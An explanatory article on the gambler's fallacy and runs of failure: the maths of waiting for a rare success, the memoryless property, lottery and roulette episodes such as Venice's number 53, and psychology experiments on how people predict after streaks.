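# The gambler's fallacy and the dry-spell illusion: how runs of failure mislead people who keep trying

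## How long a run of misses can last by chance

A person who keeps trying for something unlikely will usually miss many times before succeeding. If a player wins a prize each time a fair twenty-sided die shows a seven, each roll has a 5% chance of success, and about one player in five will miss on all of the first thirty rolls. People in the middle of such a run tend to conclude either that a seven is due or that rolling again is pointless. Both conclusions are mistaken, because the misses have no effect on the next roll.

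The belief that a seven is due is an example of the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect an outcome to be more likely because it has not occurred lately, although its chance is fixed. Both experiments and betting records document this error. The opposite error is feeling that a run of misses makes further tries less worthwhile when the chance of success has not changed. It has no settled name, and "dry-spell illusion" is only a descriptive label. Here, a dry spell is an unbroken run of misses, a try is one attempt, and the success rate is the chance that a single try succeeds.

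### Waiting for the first success

The arithmetic of dry spells assumes that tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of any later one. Rolls of a die are independent, but draws from a pack of cards are not, unless the player puts each card back. Someone who turns over 51 cards without finding the ace of spades is certain to find it on the last, so a success can be due when cards are not put back.

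Because the tries are independent, their probabilities of missing can be multiplied. If each try succeeds with probability p, then n tries in a row all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the die, this is 0.95ⁿ, so about 36% of players miss on all of their first 20 rolls, and about 4.6% miss on all of their first 60.

The wait is the number of tries up to and including the first success. If each try succeeds with probability p, the average wait is 1/p. Random's *The Geometric Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability text, includes a short proof. Let E be the average wait. The player always makes at least one try. With probability 1 − p it misses, and she is back where she began, with an average of E tries ahead of her. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, or 20 rolls for the die.

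Most players wait less than that average, because a minority of very long waits pulls it up. The most likely wait is a single roll, at 5%. Two rolls come next at 4.75%, and each further length is slightly less likely than the one before, with no upper limit. Dr. Drang (2016), in *Rolls and runs*, adds up the chances for this die roll by roll and finds that the total first passes one half at the fourteenth roll, where it reaches 51.2%. Solving 0.95ⁿ = ½ gives n = 13.51.

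Abraham de Moivre derived a rule of thumb for this halfway point in his eighteenth-century book *The Doctrine of Chances*. For any long shot, the number of tries needed for an even chance of success is about 0.7 times the odds against success on one try (0.7 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2). For a lottery of 1710 with 39 blanks to each prize, that is 27 or 28 tickets. For a die with odds of 19 to 1 against a seven, it is 13.3 rolls.

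### Twenty tries at one in twenty

Twenty tries at a one-in-twenty chance have a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of producing at least one success. The figure is nearly the same for any n tries at a rate of 1/n. The probability that all n miss is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. When n is large, the logarithm of 1 − 1/n is close to −1/n, so the logarithm of the whole product is close to −1 and the product is close to 1/e, or 0.368. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one success. The approximation is good even for small n. *It's a 10% chance which I did 10 times*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 67% for five tries, 65% for ten and 64% for twenty.

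Twenty rolls yield one seven on average, which is probably why a seven seems certain in twenty rolls. But about 36% of players get none, 38% get one, and 26% get two or more. The extra sevens in the last group balance the players who get none.

FlowingData's *Simulation for Probability of Success* disputes the podcaster Andrew Huberman's claim that if the chance of pregnancy is 20% on each try, something must be wrong after five or six tries without success. If the chance stays at 20%, about 74% of couples would conceive within six tries, and roughly a quarter would not, even with nothing wrong.

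### Why the wait has no memory

Suppose the player has now missed 60 times, which happens to about one player in 22. Her chance of at least one seven in the next 20 rolls is still 64%, the same as before she started. Her chance of missing all 20 is the chance that a wait lasts beyond 80 rolls divided by the chance that it lasts beyond 60. That is 0.95⁸⁰/0.95⁶⁰, or 0.95²⁰, so the 60 misses cancel out. Mathematicians call this the memoryless property. Random proves it for runs of any length and also proves the converse, that a wait counted in whole tries has this property only if its chance of outlasting n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The player's average remaining wait is therefore still 20 rolls, which brings her average total wait, counted from the first roll, to 80.

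An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains the same property with a story. A friend watches a series of tries and calls you into the room after the fifth. The tries you see behave like the start of a new series, whatever happened in the first five.

The series starts afresh after sixty straight misses, just as it does after the fifth try. MIT's *The Basics of Stochastic Processes* (2018) gives a more general result. The series starts afresh at any moment an observer picks by looking only at the past and present, however remarkable that past may be. A player who stops to take stock after her sixtieth miss has picked her moment this way. The series does not start afresh if the observer picks the moment by looking into the future. In the lecture's example, the friend has seen a recording of the tries and calls you in just before a run of successes.

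So if a 5% chance of the prize was worth the trouble of the first roll, it is worth the trouble of the sixty-first, as long as the prize and the cost of rolling are the same and she knows that the die is fair. (When nobody knows the success rate, misses are also evidence about the rate, which is a different problem.)

Each success also starts a new wait, independent of the last, so anyone who keeps trying will eventually have a long one. A player who rolls until she has ten sevens makes about 200 rolls. Each of her ten waits has a 4.6% chance of including 60 or more misses, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰, or about 38%.

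Italy's state lottery is a larger example with nearly the same success rate. In 2005, according to Paddy Agnew's *What's in a number?*, officials drew five numbers out of 90 in each of ten cities twice a week, so a given number had a 5.6% chance in any one city's draw. In Venice the number 53 did not appear for 182 draws, until February 9, 2005, according to 9colonne's *Six years ago the historical draw took place at the Italian lottery*. A single wait has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of lasting that long. But the ten cities together drew 50 numbers on each date, and every number drawn began a new wait, so some 5,200 waits began each year. At that rate, an absence of 182 draws should occur somewhere in Italy about once in six years. The record that 9colonne gives, 257 draws without a 53 on the lottery's additional national wheel, is harder to explain by chance, because an absence that long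 should occur only once in a few centuries.

### How proportions settle without any correction

People who believe a success is due can cite a real theorem, the law of large numbers, which states that the proportion of successes approaches the success rate as independent tries accumulate. A textbook lesson titled *Law of Large Numbers* sketches the proof. The average of n results has the same expected value as a single result, but its variance, a measure of scatter, is only one nth as large and so shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the lesson, Rosencrantz, from Tom Stoppard's play, asks how the share of tails can return to one half after a coin has landed heads 85 times in a row, unless tails is now more likely.

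Sixty rolls yield three sevens on average, so the player who has missed 60 times is three short. Over the next 940 rolls she should still expect sevens 5% of the time, which is 47 sevens and brings her total to 47 in 1,000, or 4.7%. By the ten-thousandth roll she should expect a total of 497, or 4.97%. The proportion gets close to 5% even though she is still three sevens short on average, because three is a large share of the sevens expected from 60 rolls and a tiny share of the 500 expected from 10,000. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman write that deviations are not corrected as the process goes on, "they are merely diluted". They attribute the gambler's fallacy to a common belief that chance corrects itself, so that after a long run of red on the roulette wheel most people think black is due.

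The gap between the actual and the expected number of successes tends to widen as tries accumulate. According to course notes from UC Santa Cruz, the typical gap after n tosses of a fair coin is √n/2 heads, which grows with n. As a share of all tosses, it is 1/(2√n), which shrinks. The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times, and *Probability and the Law of Large Numbers*, an encyclopedia entry, gives some of his running totals. After 30 tosses he had 17 heads, two more than half, so the proportion was 0.567. After 10,000 he had 5,067, which is 67 more than half, but the proportion had fallen to 0.5067. For the player with the die, the typical gap after 10,000 rolls is about 22 sevens in either direction, so a shortfall of three left over from an early dry spell would be hard to notice.

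The law of large numbers takes more trials to have much effect than most people suppose. In *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy*, an article in the magazine Chance, Steven Tijms calculates that the share of heads lands between 48% and 52% in only 38% of series of 100 tosses, and that it takes about 2,500 tosses to make this 95% likely. The player would need around 1,800 rolls to be equally confident that her share of sevens lay between 4% and 6%. Tijms also shows that long runs are normal. A run of at least five identical results occurs in 97% of all series of 100 tosses, and one of at least seven in 54%. Longer series contain longer runs, but the longest run grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses (about 7 in 100 tosses, about 13 in 10,000). The longest run therefore makes up a shrinking share of the tosses, and the proportion of heads can settle near 50% without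 an opposite run to offset it.

### Why most tries fall inside long waits

Most rolls occur during long waits, even though most waits are short. Imagine 1,000 players who each roll until the first seven. Together they make about 20,000 rolls. Some 358 of them still have no seven after 20 rolls, and since past rolls don't affect later ones, each of these players needs another 20 on average, or 40 in all. They make about 14,300 rolls, or 72% of the total. The other 642 players make the remaining 5,700 or so, fewer than nine each on average. In general, the share of all tries that fall inside waits longer than m tries is (1 − p)ᵐ(1 + mp), where p is the chance of success on each try.

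| Rolls (m) | Waits longer than m rolls | Share of all rolls inside those waits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49% | 83% |
| 20 | 36% | 72% |
| 40 | 13% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.6% |

A roll picked at random from all 20,000 is 40 times as likely to fall in a given wait of 40 rolls as in a given wait of one roll. The average length of the wait it belongs to must therefore weight each wait by its length, which means dividing the average squared wait, (2 − p)/p², by the average wait, 1/p. The result is (2 − p)/p, which is 39 for the die. Counting outwards from the chosen roll gives the same answer. On average, 19 misses lie between it and the previous seven, and 19 more rolls follow it in the same wait, which makes 39 with the roll itself.

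Mathematicians call this effect the waiting-time paradox or inspection paradox, and usually illustrate it with bus stops. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (Masuda and Porter, 2020) uses a timetable in which each hour has six gaps of four minutes and three gaps of twelve. Only a third of the gaps are long, but they take up 36 of the 60 minutes, so a passenger who turns up at random has a 60% chance of landing in one. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) derives the general rule, for gaps of any length, that a random moment falls in a gap with probability proportional to the gap's length. The paper includes a translation of an essay by the Japanese physicist Torahiko Terada, which seems to be one of the earliest careful accounts of the effect. Terada timed Tokyo's trams, and on a June evening in 1922 he found that one passed about every two and a half minutes on average. In the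 southbound direction, none came for the first ten minutes, and then four came in the next five.

Someone who rolls the die for many years spends far more of her time in dry spells than their number would suggest. At a typical moment, she has had about 19 misses since the last seven, even without bad luck. If she judges by the rolls she remembers, a wait will seem to take about 40 rolls. That is accurate for the wait a typical roll falls in, but her next wait will still average 20 rolls.

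## The belief that a success is due

A player commits the gambler's fallacy if she has good reason to know that the tries are independent and the success rate is fixed, but still shifts her estimate of the next outcome against the recent run. With the twenty-sided die, she might put the chance of a seven above 5% after 60 misses, or below 5% after three sevens in a row. When one part of this definition is missing, expecting a change can be correct, or at least sensible.

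Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy* defines the error in terms of a fair gambling device, but the outcomes don't have to be equally likely. If a player knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance of heads after five heads is still 60%, and expecting less is the same mistake. When a reader objected that nobody can be certain a device is fair, the site's editor replied that no die is perfectly symmetrical, and that an approximately fair one is enough to make the reasoning fallacious.

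The player's knowledge matters because some people misunderstand the device. If a gambler wrongly thinks that a slot machine pays out on a schedule, it makes sense for her to expect a win after many losses.

Clinicians sometimes use the term "gambler's fallacy" more loosely. Fallacy Files quotes a 2008 United States Tax Court case about a lottery winner who spent most of his waking hours at slot machines. A psychologist testified that pathological gamblers take the fallacy to a delusional level, believing they will win back all their losses if they play long enough. The court accepted that psychologists and mathematicians define the term differently. The belief she described is false, since slot machines take in more than they pay out, but a gambler could hold it without thinking that a loss makes the next win more likely.

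### When a success really is due

*A Gambler's Verity World*, a short essay, describes an imaginary world in which all chance works like drawing cards without putting them back. Before every 100 coin flips, nature shuffles a hidden list of 50 heads and 50 tails, and the flips follow that list. If the first ten flips are heads, 40 heads and 50 tails remain, so the next flip has only a 44% chance of heads. In this world tails really is due, until the list runs out and the chance returns to one half.

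Game designers do something similar on purpose, because long runs of bad luck are no fun. The essay's example is the video game Dota 2, where the chance of some events rises with each miss. Suppose a game starts at a 0.38% chance of success, adds 0.38 percentage points after every miss, and returns to 0.38% after a success. In the long run about one try in 20 succeeds, as with the die. But a player who has missed 60 times has a 23% chance on her next try, so she is right to feel that a success is due. Dry spells that long are also rarer, happening in about one wait in 1,900, compared with one in 22 for the die.

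If a coin may be biased, a run of heads should raise, not lower, the estimated chance of another head. Suppose a player is 99% sure that a coin is fair and allows a 1% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. After 21 heads in a row, the chance that the coin is biased is about 32%, and the chance that the next flip is heads is about 53%.

If the tries are independent and the rate is fixed but unknown, the direction of the shift does not depend on what she believed at the start. If θ is the unknown chance of heads, the chance of another head after k heads is E[θᵏ⁺¹]/E[θᵏ], where E averages over the values she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each was. This ratio never falls as k grows, because each head makes the coins that favour heads more plausible. So uncertainty about the rate is never a reason to expect a reversal. A success can be due only if the tries are linked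 or the rate changes.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a similar case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. An urn holds four balls, some white and some black, and all three possible mixtures are equally likely. Someone draws a white ball and puts it back. The chance that the next ball is white is now 7/12, or 58%. Yet the chance that the next four draws are all black is 7.6%, which is higher than the 6.25% for an urn with two balls of each colour. After the white draw, a mostly black urn is less likely but still possible, and such an urn often produces long runs of black. In the same way, someone unsure of the success rate should expect long dry spells more often than she would if she knew that the rate equalled her average guess.

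### Laplace on births and lottery numbers

Laplace's chapter on illusions also contains what some psychologists call the first published account of the gambler's fallacy. Some sources date this account to 1796, but Miller and Gelman (2018) note in *Laplace's theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases* that the chapter first appeared in full in the fourth edition, in 1819. They acknowledge that earlier writers had considered the fallacy.

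Laplace had met men who longed for a son and grew anxious when they heard that other families had had boys that month. They thought the numbers of boys and girls had to balance by the end of the month, so each boy born to another family made a girl more likely for them. Laplace traced the error to treating births like balls drawn from an urn without being put back. Taking out a white ball makes a black one more likely only when the urn holds a limited number of balls, and births have no such limit. If anything, he added, a large excess of boys might point to a common cause, which would make the next birth more likely to be a boy.

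Laplace also described crowds who rushed to bet on any number that the French lottery had not drawn for a long time. He thought that people go back in their minds to the start of the run. Ten heads in a row are very unlikely (1 in 1,024 with a fair coin). After nine heads, people still feel that improbability and apply it to the tenth throw, although the unlikely run of nine has already happened. Laplace thought that nine heads made a tenth more likely, because they suggested a coin that favoured heads.

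He did not extend this to the lottery, where officials mixed all the numbers before each draw. He thought the players who bet on the numbers that had come up most often were just as mistaken. He had calculated how far several of these numbers departed from the average, and found nothing that chance could not explain.

### The number 53

Italians behaved much like Laplace's crowds when the number 53 went undrawn in the Venice lottery from 2003 to 2005. By the 178th draw without it, people had staked €3.2 billion on it in 18 months, according to Agnew. One woman bet €53,000 and then turned to loan sharks. A bank clerk lost his job for taking nearly €1 million from clients' accounts to bet on the number. Agnew also links several deaths to the craze. When 53 came up on the 183rd draw, the lottery paid out €513 million, according to 9colonne, less than a sixth of what people had staked by the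 178th draw.

The belief that 53 was due harmed players by leading them to bet more and to keep raising their stakes as their losses grew. The Italian lottery pays fixed odds, so a euro on 53 lost as much on average as a euro on any other number. Laplace had already criticised players who stake on the same number until it comes up, betting enough each time to cover everything they have lost. He wrote that the scheme leaves the odds against them unchanged while they risk a very large part of their fortune at each draw.

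After the draw, a lottery columnist in VareseNews (2005) hoped that readers who had sworn never to chase an overdue number again would keep their promise. Overdue numbers have stayed popular. When 27 had not come up in Rome for 132 draws, it was the country's most-played number, with more than €3 million staked on it per draw, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Lotto uscito il 27 a Roma previste vincite per 40 milioni*.

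Zazoom's *Ritardatari del Lotto* (2026), a ranking of the overdue numbers on the lottery's 11 wheels, put 25 in Turin first, with an absence of 124 draws. Each wheel has 90 numbers, so on any given day an average of about 0.8 numbers across all the wheels should be at least that overdue by chance. The longest absence on the list is therefore about as long as chance would produce.

### Black at Monte Carlo

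The best-known example of the gambler's fallacy is a night of roulette at the Monte Carlo casino on August 18, 1913, when the ball is supposed to have landed on black 26 times in a row. From about the fifteenth black, players rushed to bet on red, doubling and tripling their stakes. After the twentieth, they thought the chance of another black was less than one in a million. The casino made millions of francs.

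The evidence for this story is thin. Fallacy Files takes it from *How to Take a Chance*, a popular book that Darrell Huff and Irving Geis published in 1959, and cites no record from 1913. The account of what the players were thinking is harder to trust than the run itself, which is plausible. On a wheel with a single zero, a run of at least 26 of the same colour begins about once in 133 million spins. A table with 500 spins a day would produce one about every 730 years, but a few hundred such tables would produce one every few years.

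If the account is right, the players made the mistake that Laplace described. Before the first spin, the chance of 21 blacks in a row was about 1 in 3.7 million. After 20 blacks, the chance of one more was 18/37, or 48.6%. Players who suspected that the wheel was biased should have bet on black. Fallacy Files describes a gambler at Monte Carlo who noticed that one wheel seemed to favour certain numbers and bet on them. He won a small fortune, until the casino moved the wheels around overnight and he began to lose.

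### Reasoning backwards from a rare result

People can also draw mistaken conclusions about the past. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that the person has been rolling for some time, because a double six is unlikely on the first attempt.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why this is wrong. Let M be the hypothesis that there were many earlier rolls, and U the observation that this roll is a double six. Earlier rolls have no effect on this one, so P(U | M) = P(U) = 1/36. The theorem gives P(M | U) = P(U | M) × P(M) / P(U), which is just P(M). Seeing the double six should therefore not change how likely the gambler thinks a long session is.

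Other evidence would justify her conclusion. If she learned only that a double six had come up at some point that evening, she should lean towards a long session, because the chance of at least one double six is 94% in 100 rolls and 2.8% in a single roll. She should also lean that way if a friend had promised to fetch her as soon as a double six came up, because the chance that she was seeing the first roll would then be 1 in 36.

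The psychologists Daniel Oppenheimer and Benoît Monin tested whether people make a similar mistake, which they called the retrospective gambler's fallacy. Hacking's gambler infers that there were earlier rolls, whereas Oppenheimer and Monin told participants that there had been earlier rolls or flips and asked how many. In one experiment, 108 Stanford students imagined walking into a room and watching a man flip a coin five times. In another, 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino. Each student got one version of the scene.

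| What the students imagined seeing | Average guess at the number of earlier flips or rolls |
|---|---|
| Five heads | 16.2 |
| Three heads and two tails | 8.7 |
| Three dice, all sixes | 34.2 |
| Two dice, both sixes | 10.6 |
| Three dice, two sixes and a three | 3.2 |

The scenes contain no information about the past, so no single guess is wrong, but the students erred by letting their guesses depend on the result. Rarity alone does not explain the guesses. Two sixes on two dice are twice as likely as two sixes and a three on three dice, yet the students guessed that more rolls had come before the two-dice result. They seem to have judged by how random the result looked.

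Oppenheimer and Monin then asked 31 people at Princeton to guess how many rolls had come before a triple six and before a roll of two, four and five. Among the 28 who gave usable answers, the average guess was 20.4 for the triple six and 12.7 for the other roll, but half of them gave the same number for both. So the mistake is common but far from universal, at least when people can compare the two cases.

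A last experiment used everyday stories, such as a boy at the beach who finds either some shells or a fish skeleton. People who read the version with the rarer result guessed that the character had done the activity more often before. This is weaker evidence of a fallacy because experience can raise the success rate in such activities, so a golfer who hits a hole in one has probably played more than average.

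Hacking originally targeted the argument in cosmology that there are probably many universes because ours seems finely tuned for life. According to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Hacking argued that the physicist John Wheeler's theory of an oscillating universe involves the inverse gambler's fallacy, and the philosopher Roger White later extended the charge to all theories of many universes. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) rejects the charge. Bradley (2009) also rejects it in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, and argues that whether it holds depends on how a universe comes to be the one we observe, much as it matters whether the gambler walked in by chance or a friend fetched her.

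## What people predict after a streak

The gamblers at Monte Carlo and the Italians who bet on 53 thought that an outcome was due. Betting records from ordinary lotteries give a better idea of how common this belief is than two famous episodes can. In *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play*, Clotfelter and Cook (1991) studied Maryland's daily numbers game, where players bet on a three-digit number that has a 1 in 1,000 chance in each draw. As soon as a number won, the amount bet on it fell sharply, and it took several months to return to its old level.

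Players apparently felt that a number was unlikely to win twice in quick succession. Their reaction looks like a gradually fading memory of the last win. If they had expected the numbers to take turns, they would have avoided a recent winner for much longer than a few months, because each number wins only about once in 1,000 daily draws, or once in almost three years.

In Maryland, every winning fifty-cent bet paid $250, whatever the number, so players lost nothing by avoiding numbers that had recently won (Terrell, 1994). In New Jersey's three-digit game, a number pays more when fewer people bet on it, so the recent winning numbers that players avoid are better value than the rest. Terrell found the fallacy there too, even though it lowers what players can expect to win.

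In some lotteries players do the opposite. Kong, Granic and colleagues (2020), in *Judgment Error in Lottery Play*, found the gambler's fallacy in a Chinese three-digit lottery, but not in a southeast Asian game that draws 23 winning four-digit numbers at a time, where past winners attracted a larger share of later bets. In their online experiments imitating lotteries with one, two or three winning numbers, the number of prizes affected how people bet. Danish lotto players show both tendencies, avoiding numbers from the previous week's draw but favouring numbers that have come up several weeks in a row. Psychologists call the expectation that a streak will continue a belief in the "hot hand", after basketball players who seem unable to miss.

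In casinos, too, the pattern depends on the game. The economists Rachel Croson and James Sundali used security video to record bets at roulette tables. According to *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), they found that gamblers bet more on a colour after a long streak of the opposite one. Choi, Kim and Son note in *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies* (2025) that when betting on a single roulette number, some players choose one that has come up often lately while others avoid it. They also cite casino records from 2025 in which baccarat players followed streaks and stopped betting on an outcome once its streak had broken.

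People who are not gambling may also expect reversals. Austin Bradley's *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events* (2024) lists several professions whose decisions fit this pattern, including the judges, loan officers and baseball umpires in a 2016 paper by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue. A judge who has just granted asylum to several people in a row may suspect that the next claim is less likely to deserve it, and so read it more sceptically. If the order of the cases has nothing to do with their merits, this is unfair to the next applicant. Decisions like these are weaker evidence of the fallacy than bets on roulette colours, because a judge may also want to keep her approval rate steady, or may find an average claim weak after a strong one.

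### Machines, people and known odds

Rao and Hastie (2023) studied what people believe about the odds and why, which bets and verdicts do not show. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* reports their six experiments with 1,351 online participants. Each person saw 18 sequences of eight outcomes, revealed one at a time, and predicted the ninth outcome in each. Six of the sequences ended in a streak of two to seven identical outcomes.

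Some people thought they were seeing red and blue balls drawn from a bingo cage, with each ball put back before the next draw. Others thought they were seeing the ups and downs of an analyst's investments or a company's share price. In three of the experiments people stated the probability of the next outcome, and in the other three they chose one.

In the first two experiments, Rao and Hastie did not tell people how often each outcome occurred. Most people expected streaks to continue, and each extra outcome in a streak raised the average predicted probability of continuation by about five percentage points. Expecting longer streaks to continue was sensible even for the bingo cage, because people did not know its mixture of colours. But a fifth of the people who gave probabilities for the cage expected continuation less as streaks grew.

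In the next two experiments, everyone learned that the rate was exactly 50%. For the analyst and the company, people still gave streaks of four or more a better than 50% chance of continuing. That is not clearly a mistake, because a share price that rises half the time could still rise in runs. For the bingo cage, which held 50 red and 50 blue balls, the right answer was always 50%, but people's average estimate of the chance that the streak would continue was lower at every streak length. When people simply chose a colour, only 20% to 30% chose the one that would continue the streak.

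In the last two experiments, the rate for each sequence was equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%, so the right answer depends on the streak. After one blue ball and seven reds, for example, the chance of another red is 72%. When people stated probabilities, their average answers for the cage and the company rose towards 75% as the streak grew, much as they should have. For the analyst, their answers were about ten percentage points too high after streaks of four or more, and after the longest streaks they went above 75%, the highest rate possible.

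The fallacy was therefore common only for a mechanical device with a known, fixed rate, the kind that casinos and lotteries use. When Rao and Hastie asked people how they had made their predictions, 18% of those who gave probabilities for the 50% cage, and 30% of those who chose colours, talked about outcomes balancing out.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, also found that people's predictions depend on where they think a sequence comes from. They showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of successes and failures, and told them that they came from rolls of dice, a human forecaster or an AI model. People expected streaks to reverse much more when they thought the outcomes came from dice. Their reactions to streaks from the human and the AI model did not differ detectably.

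Findings differ more on how long a streak must be to set off the fallacy. When Rao and Hastie's participants had to choose an outcome, about two thirds expected a streak of just two to end, whatever the source. Xue, He and colleagues (2012), in *The Gambler's Fallacy Is Associated with Weak Affective Decision Making*, found the reverse for short streaks. They told 438 Chinese students that a computer would pick red or black cards at random, and had them guess each colour, winning or losing one yuan each time. After streaks of one to three, the students mostly guessed that the last colour would come up again. After streaks of four or more, they guessed the other colour 58.4% of the time.

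Speed may explain part of the difference, because Xue and colleagues allowed only two seconds for each guess. Rao and Hastie cite several studies in which people under time pressure were more likely to expect a streak to continue. The 58.4% is also an average that includes some people who always guessed against a long streak and others who never did. Students with higher scores on tests of intelligence and memory were slightly more likely to guess against a long streak (the correlation was 0.17). Every guess had an even chance, so this strategy didn't lower their chance of being right.

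### Streaks of the player's own misses

A person who guesses outcomes can follow two sequences: the outcomes and her own record of right and wrong guesses. For the player who wants a seven, the two match, since every roll that is not a seven is a miss. In a game of red or black they can differ, so psychologists can test which one people react to.

In one experiment, 32 students guessed the colour on 200 spins of a computerised roulette wheel and rated their confidence each time. After a run of one colour, they tended to choose the other. But their confidence rose during winning streaks and fell during losing ones, as if they expected their own streaks to continue. Every guess had a 50% chance of being right, so their falling confidence resembles the dry-spell illusion.

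Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, tried to repeat this result in three experiments, each with about 40 students and 90 spins. They confirmed the reaction to colours. Each extra spin in a run of one colour cut a student's odds of choosing that colour by about a quarter. In the two experiments that measured confidence, students were less confident after a loss than after a win, but a long losing streak had no more effect than a single loss.

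In the other experiment, students staked between 10p and 90p on each guess instead of rating their confidence. Each extra loss in a losing streak raised the odds of an above-average bet by about 32%, while winning streaks had no reliable effect. These figures leave out about a quarter of the students, mainly those who always chose the same colour or always gave the same bet or rating.

Gambling researchers call this behaviour loss chasing and consider it the main sign of a gambling problem. Studer and colleagues cite examples from outside the laboratory. At a horse-racing track, bets tended to grow during the day as most people fell further behind. In online poker, experienced players who had lost more than $1,000 in one hand played more aggressively in the next.

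The students raised their bets during losing streaks, but their confidence did not rise, as it should have if they thought a win was due. This counts against the gambler's fallacy as the cause of loss chasing. Studer and colleagues prefer an explanation from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. A player who is already well behind therefore has little to fear from another loss, and a lot to gain from a win that would bring her back to where she started. Studer and colleagues cite evidence that the extra risk-taking disappears when people hand over the money they have lost instead of keeping a running total.

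Bets in this experiment broke even on average, unlike lottery bets, so chasing only made the students' results more variable. The Italians who kept raising their stakes on 53 may have thought the number was due, wanted to win their money back, or both. Explaining that the draws are independent would correct the belief that 53 was due, but it wouldn't remove the desire to recover losses.

Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017), in *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler's Fallacy*, argue that people expect a reversal only when a run of outcomes coincides with a run of their own wrong guesses. They asked 100 people online to guess whether the sum of two dice would be odd or even, and analysed the answers of the 72 who seemed to be paying attention. Without telling them, they arranged for the dice to give four odd sums in a row in one game and four even sums in another. Then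 they looked at the next guess. Their group sizes and test scores imply these counts for the two games together:

| The person's last two or more guesses during the run | Cases | Next guess was that the run would end |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 77 | 69 (90%) |
| Some right, some wrong | 50 | 27 (54%) |
| All right | 17 | 6 (35%) |

The difference is large, but it may not come from the experience of failing. Each sum is either odd or even, so anyone who was wrong throughout a run of odd sums must have guessed even every time. The people in the first row were already betting against the run, and the people in the last row were betting with it, so both groups may simply have been sticking to a strategy. In other games the experimenters rigged the dice to make everyone lose four guesses in a row. That did not solve the problem, because only people who kept repeating the same guess then saw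 a run.

### Naming an outcome or stating its chance

Most of these experiments asked for a point prediction, in which people name the next outcome ("heads"). Fewer asked for a probability judgment, in which people say how likely an outcome is ("60% heads"). The two methods can give very different impressions of the same belief. If everyone thought heads had a 51% chance after four tails, everyone might predict heads, and a tiny error would look large. A person who knows the chance is exactly 50% also has to name something, and she may say heads after four tails just for variety.

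Whether it seems worthwhile to keep rolling depends on how likely the player thinks a seven is, and a prediction of a single outcome does not show that.

Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, criticized earlier research because most studies had collected only point predictions, and the few that had asked for probabilities used sequences whose outcomes were not independent. In Rao and Hastie's study, for example, 12 of the 18 sequences ended with a change of outcome, while independent draws at a 50% rate would end that way only half the time. People who noticed this might reasonably have expected more changes.

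Xiang and colleagues therefore ran five experiments with truly independent sequences. In each, 150 people saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. Their point predictions showed a clear gambler's fallacy, but Xiang and colleagues did not find one in the probability judgments. They also tested whether people produce a point prediction by sampling from their probability judgment, so that someone who thinks blue is 55% likely says "blue" 55% of the time. The predictions did not fit this idea. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide what to answer, and not when they work out the chances, as several leading theories assume.

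Two groups of researchers reanalysed the same data in 2026. One group, van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced all the main results from the processed data and the original code. Without the raw data, they could not check whether the results depended on how quickly people answered or whether people were paying attention. Their simpler tests also showed that the last ball alone pushed people towards expecting the other colour, and that this effect grew with the length of the streak. Both findings held for probability judgments as well as point predictions. They agreed with Xiang and colleagues that the two kinds of answer are fundamentally different.

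*A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* is a reanalysis that also finds strong evidence of the fallacy in the probability judgments, although its first version noted that not all participants showed it. It disputes the claim that the two kinds of answer are disconnected, because two existing types of model, after some adjustment, account for both reasonably well.

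This question is hard to settle with random sequences because they contain few long streaks. If two colours are equally likely, only about 6% of sequences end in a streak of five or more, so someone who sees 18 sequences will see about one such streak on average. The reanalysis recommends stratified sampling, which means choosing sequences at random within set categories, so that uncommon patterns appear often enough to study.

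In a separate experiment, Austin Bradley showed 201 people the first 14 tosses of simulated sequences from a fair coin and asked them 60 questions about the fifteenth toss. In half of the questions, they bet on heads or tails. One side usually paid slightly more, so an unbiased person would always choose it. If both sides paid the same, either guess would be equally good. In the other questions, people estimated how often heads would come up and earned more for accurate estimates.

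People's bets followed the gambler's fallacy. When they saw the tosses as a string of letters, each extra head among the last four made them about five percentage points less likely to bet on heads. But their estimates of the frequency of heads rose by about 1.6 points for each extra head among the middle four tosses. Showing the tosses as a graph made no significant difference. About a fifth of the people answered 50% to every question about frequency.

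The same people saw the same kinds of sequences in both formats, so their background or skill cannot explain the difference. Bradley suggests that the frequency questions led people to doubt that the coin was fair and to estimate its bias from the tosses. That would explain a rise in their estimates, but it also means the two formats may have prompted people to think about different things.

| Study | Sequences | Point predictions or bets | Probability or frequency judgments |
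|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Hastie, cage at 50% | Chosen by the researchers | Reversal | Reversal |
| Austin Bradley | Random | Reversal | Continuation |
| Xiang and colleagues | Random | Reversal | No clear fallacy |
| van den Berg and colleagues | Same data as Xiang and colleagues | Reversal | Reversal |
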